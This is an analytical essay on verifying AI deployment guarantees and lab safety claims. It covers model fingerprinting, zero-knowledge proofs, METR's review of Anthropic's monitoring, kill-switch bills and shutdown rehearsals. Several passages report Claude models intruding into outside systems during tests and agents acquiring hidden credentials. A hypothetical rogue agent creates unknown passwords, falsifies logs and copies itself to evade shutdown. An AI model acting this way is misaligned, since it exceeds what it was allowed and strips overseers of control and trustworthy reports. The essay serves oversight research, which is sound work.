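Allies have the opposite concern and want the country that supplies their AI to prove that it won't stop them from using it. Europe began asking for this in earnest after Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026. Within days, the European Commission warned that measures against the risks of advanced AI shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest that Europeans "can safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Leaders there also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners".

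The obvious place for a guarantee was Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, which the EU joined in late June. Reiners recounts that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his top request was access to advanced American chips and models. He came home without even an informal assurance. Washington had, however, informally promised that members wouldn't have to copy its export controls on chips, which had persuaded France to drop its objections.

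In November the United States wanted to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. The EU's membership therefore did not guarantee access, and the trusted-partner scheme was only being discussed. Negotiators who want technical guarantees would probably have to draft them from scratch.

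Technology could back some promises much better than others:

| Promise | What an ally could check | What would still depend on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An installed model will keep running | The ally holds the weights and can decrypt them alone, and the model passes a long disconnection test | Access to newer models |
| Installed GPUs will keep working | No licence or certificate that the system needs can expire without a local replacement | Delivery of new GPUs, beyond any spares in stock |
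| The software will stay secure | The ally's engineers can build, sign and install their own patches | The supplier's help with difficult faults |
| A rented model will stay available | Very little, since the supplier runs the servers | Almost everything |

Europe's requests were mainly about future chips and models that American companies run themselves, where technology can offer the least assurance. To get stronger evidence, Europe would have to ask for something else, such as encrypted copies of the weights in European data centres. It would also need to be able to release the decryption key on its own, at least once a dispute begins, or Washington would keep a veto.

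The supplier's side could reasonably object that if a government had given up every means of stopping a model abroad, it could not have acted on the report that led to the June withdrawal, however dangerous the flaw. AI companies would also worry about theft of their weights. One compromise would let the supplier withhold new versions but leave the power to stop an installed one with the ally's own authorities. Those authorities would promise to act on serious warnings, and the supplier would have to trust the ally.

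Allies could keep a reserve of GPUs and spare parts so that a supply guarantee doesn't depend on goodwill alone. The IAEA has done this with nuclear fuel since 2019, keeping low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose normal supply fails for political or other exceptional reasons. A GPU reserve would lose value faster than uranium because chips age quickly, but it would give a country a year or two to prepare before a cut-off took effect.

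An assessor could test a clause such as "For 24 months after any American export restriction, no American party can stop a model already installed in the EU, and its European operator can patch and restart it without American help." The Commission could check much of that with a disconnection test before signing.

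## Verifying what AI labs say about their own deployments

An American lab that signed such a clause might have to stop promising at home that it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Labs make at least four safety claims that depend on their control planes. The assessor at the ministry hoped to find that an outsider lacked a power, but an assessor at a lab checks that the lab has that power and uses it.

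| Claim | A testable version | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model is the one that evaluators tested | Every answer sold under this name in October came from the weights the evaluators tested | A fingerprint of those weights that the evaluators recorded, and proof linking answers to it |
| The safeguards and monitoring are on | Classifiers screen every request, and no AI agent inside the lab runs unmonitored | A list of all agents, the running configuration, and planted violations that the monitoring should catch |
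| The weights are secure | No employee can copy the weights out alone | Key and access logs, recordings of outgoing traffic, and attempts by hired attackers |
| The lab can withdraw the model | The lab can stop every copy within an hour | A list of all copies and a timed shutdown |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, claims that several kinds of catastrophic harm are "likely to be mitigated". The measures it relies on include weight security, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and blocking classifiers. No single test could refute "likely", so an assessor should ask for the numbers behind it, such as the share of planted violations that the monitoring caught.

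Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its model weights. These limits cap outgoing data, as the ministry's daily allowance does. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's more exact commitment on model identity, to make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights".

AI labs' published procedures for withdrawing models or customer access mostly cover routine business. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy describes how the company can slow, suspend or terminate a customer's access, and that OpenAI gives advance notice before it retires a model. Neither lab claims in these procedures that it could immediately stop every copy of a model.

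### Seven ways to verify a model in use

In September 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while people use them, including seven for verification. He compared them with what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS documented for their customers in May.

| Mechanism | What the four companies offered | Ansari's rating |
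|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Nothing through their model interfaces, though Google and AWS rent out TEEs separately | Two to three years away |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a stated model gave an answer without revealing its weights | Nothing | Needs research, five to ten years |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Nothing | Needs research, five to ten years |
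| Signed tool calls and agent records | Anthropic and Google sign parts of the model's reasoning | Deployable now |
| Reports of capability tests | AWS, OpenAI and Google offered testing tools, but none signs the results | Deployable now |
| Records of retrieved sources | All four return citations, without protection against tampering | Deployable now |
| Readable reasoning | Anthropic shows it in full or summarised, OpenAI only summarised, Google in full only in its own console | Deployable now |

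The mechanisms that customers can already use do the least to identify the model. Anthropic's signature on a piece of reasoning lets its service recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back. The signature doesn't show which weights produced the reasoning, and an assessor who doubts Anthropic would have to trust Anthropic's key. The test reports also depend on the developer's honesty. Ansari's "deployable" means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production, a much weaker standard than convincing a sceptic. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five, but was more cautious about signed tool calls and readable reasoning.

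Ansari's most useful argument is that product decisions are holding back attested inference, since the technology already exists. NVIDIA's GPUs have a confidential mode, two of the four companies already rent out TEEs, and Apple has built a consumer service, Private Cloud Compute, around attestation. But FAR.AI's workshop report says that current confidential computing typically isn't practical for large-scale use of frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. Ansari is therefore probably right about smaller models, while part of the delay for the largest ones is an engineering problem. A large buyer could test this by asking a lab to offer one of its smaller models with attestation first.

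Attestation would also help more against some opponents than others. Ansari rates seventeen of his twenty mechanisms as inadequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to deceive the assessor. He rates the other three (attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits) as only partly effective.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Without attestation, a customer can try to recognise a model by its behaviour. Suppose evaluators found that a model complied with 1% of dangerous test requests, but the lab secretly serves a cheaper version that complies with 5%. An assessor sends 100 such requests and raises the alarm if the model complies with more than three. This test would falsely accuse an honest lab about 2% of the time and miss the cheaper version about 26% of the time. With 300 requests and a limit of seven, both error rates fall below 2%.

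This works only if the assessor knows which difference to look for. More general tests compare the wording of many answers with that of answers from a trusted copy of the model. In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues at Stanford reported that such a test had a median detection rate of 77% for changes such as compression or further training, using about ten answers per prompt. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a configuration error.

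A provider that recognises the assessor's account or prompts can give the assessor the model it claims to run and everyone else a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that judging from outputs alone is unreliable.

Tests that use more than the model's output text do better. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, has the provider send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. In the paper's experiments, it detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with no false positives or negatives. But the checker needs a copy of the weights to compute the same numbers, so a customer using a model whose weights are secret would have to rely on someone who has a copy.

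A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing work from 2024. In November, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, which is much faster:

1. The provider computes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model.
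2. The evaluators ask for proofs of the answers they received during testing, which ties the commitment to the model they tested.
3. A customer who doubts a later answer asks for a proof and checks it against the same commitment. If another model wrote the answer, the provider can't produce a valid proof.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

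Proving every answer would take too much computing, but proving a sample may be practical. If a lab proved one answer in a thousand, it would need about 7% more computing. Suppose it served a million answers and 1% came from a cheaper model. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The lab would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones it must prove. Ansari's estimate of five to ten years, published less than two months before FlashProve, looks too pessimistic for checks of this kind.

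FlashProve is still a prototype. Its designers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A valid proof also doesn't cover the programs around the model, so the lab could serve the right weights with its misuse classifier switched off.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

It is harder to prove from outside that monitoring is on, because much of it covers a lab's own employees and AI agents. Labs have therefore begun to let outside evaluators in. Early in 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, ran a pilot on the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

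In October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They didn't inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback changed none of the reviewers' conclusions.

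Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

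The public version left out examples that made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so anyone who read only that version would have been too confident in the monitoring. METR's evidence was a document written by Anthropic, which would normally be weak support, but a company has little reason to invent examples of its own monitoring failing. Even the public version described some failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

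An earlier episode shows how an outside request can reveal what an internal search missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

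In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The claim that the test environment was isolated was therefore false. Trying to reach an outside address before each test would probably have revealed this, and takes far less work than searching hundreds of millions of transcripts afterwards.

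METR's access has since grown. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Kanehiro also reported that Anthropic can no longer veto the risk analysis these staff publish. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may say whether it did so and whether the redactions mattered.

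For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR is now better informed than it was in October, but the public has less of the evidence needed to check its conclusions.

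Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is understaffed and socially too close to the labs. He quotes METR's own statement that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR's criticism of the risk report is some evidence against the charge that it is too close. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. This objection is harder to answer, because METR's staff work on accounts and hardware that Anthropic provides. Embedded evaluators also lack the legal authority of the bank supervisors to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them. A law or a contract with a notice period could limit Anthropic's power to revoke access.

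### Two promises that can't both be true

A lab's promise that it can stop its model and an operator's claim of independence cannot both be true of the same copy of the model, because the lab would need to hold a kill switch and the operator is claiming that nobody else holds one.

| Where the model runs | Can the lab withdraw it? | Can the operator truthfully say that no outsider can stop it? |
|---|---|---|
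| On the lab's servers | Yes | No |
| On a cloud company's servers | Yes, if the cloud company cooperates or the lab has its own switch there | No, because the cloud company can stop it too |
| On the operator's servers, with a key that the lab releases | Yes, at the latest when the model next needs the key | No |
| On the operator's servers, with secret weights protected only by a contract | Only if the operator obeys or a court forces it to | Possibly, as far as the technology goes |
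| On the operator's servers, with open weights | No | Yes, if it passes the other checks |

Hosting by a cloud company also splits responsibility for the safeguards. Ansari found that Google screens images sent to Anthropic's models on its platform for suspected child abuse, separately from Anthropic's own filtering, and has its own terms for revoking access to Mythos and Fable. An evaluator who tested a model on Anthropic's service therefore hasn't tested all the safeguards that apply to Google's customers. The lab's claim that it can withdraw the model also needs checking, because Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access on its side during the withdrawal of June 2026.

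A lab that releases a model's weights gives up almost all of these claims. It can stop publishing new versions, but it can't recall copies, monitor them or keep their safeguards in place. Users can train away a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Controls outside the model, such as a filter in the gateway, can still work after this training, but the operator decides whether to run them.

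By becoming independent of the lab, the ministry has also taken on the lab's safety promises, including the promise to stop the model if it helps someone plan an attack. A lab that offers both hosted and downloadable models should limit its own promise to the services it can control, for example "we can withdraw this model from every service that we or our cloud partners run".

### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

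American politicians want the law to require a way to stop a model. On 18 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of an "AI kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and to House legislation from Tom Kean, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The proposals would require ways to quickly interrupt an AI system or restrict what it can do during a harmful incident, and some would let government officials order their use.

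Supporters can point to refineries and chemical plants, which have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The public is also worried. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents with "rogue" AI, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Supporters can also argue that the June withdrawal had to be improvised with export controls, whereas a dedicated law could set a threshold, a procedure and a right of appeal.

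Klaassen and Frazier object that it is unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) makes the more practical objection that the proposals settle who decides to stop a system but not how anyone would stop it. Its hypothetical example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a lab's secret weights, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the firm false logs.

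The usual ways of stopping the agent then fail. The firm's monitoring shows nothing. Revoking the agent's passwords doesn't work, because it has created others that nobody knows about. The lab can't shut it down, because the licence gave the lab no control over the firm's copy. The data centre's owner may refuse to act without a court order, and disconnecting the building from the internet requires reaching every company that provides a connection. Cutting the electricity is the last resort, but in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running when they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American authorities couldn't lawfully cut the power fast enough today.

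The scenario is invented, but Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. They also accept that cutting the power would not stop an agent that could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can act. Their argument is strongest against laws that assume a single switch exists, and weaker against a law that makes labs build and rehearse a shutdown of the models they host. Most people use the strongest models through the labs that host them.

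The proposals also combine a lab's duty to be able to stop its models with an official's power to order it to do so, though lawmakers could separate the two. The duty alone would leave foreign customers about as exposed as they are now, since labs can already switch off what they host. Adding the power would confirm what European governments feared in June, but without it the law would do nothing about a lab that refuses to act, one of the main cases Colgan and colleagues worry about. Requiring a judge's approval, or confining the order to the copies involved in the incident, would reduce the conflict without removing it.

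### Showing that a shutdown works

A written shutdown procedure proves little, and a lab can't easily switch off its main product as a demonstration. It could instead rehearse on one model in one region, or on an older model that it plans to retire:

1. The lab lists every copy of the weights, including those on cloud platforms, in research clusters and with licensees. The assessor compares the list with records of who has copied or decrypted them.
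2. The assessor opens ordinary accounts with the lab and each cloud company and sends requests every minute. Some of the accounts should be ones the lab doesn't know about.
3. The assessor starts long-running jobs and agents too, since blocking new requests may leave existing work running.
4. At a time that only the assessor knows in advance, the assessor gives the order and records when the last answer arrives from each service.
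5. Power and network readings from the servers show whether the model has stopped or only the public interface has closed.
6. Staff try to restart the model with their usual accounts, and the agents' credentials with outside services should no longer work.
7. The lab repeats the exercise with its normal control plane switched off and its most experienced engineers absent.

The June withdrawal was an unplanned test of step 4, although AWS's notice doesn't give the time of the models' last response. Anthropic showed that it could remove two models from public use with its partners' help. The withdrawal didn't test whether Anthropic could stop copies inside the company, or a model that was trying to keep running.

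A rehearsal for shutting down a rogue agent would need an adversary. The lab could have a separate team play the agent, with permission to hide credentials, start extra copies on a closed test network and falsify the logs, while the staff who run the shutdown try to find everything. An assessor could then compare results from year to year, such as 19 of 20 hidden copies found within an hour. The exercise still wouldn't cover a copy stolen before it began, because nobody would have a record of that copy.
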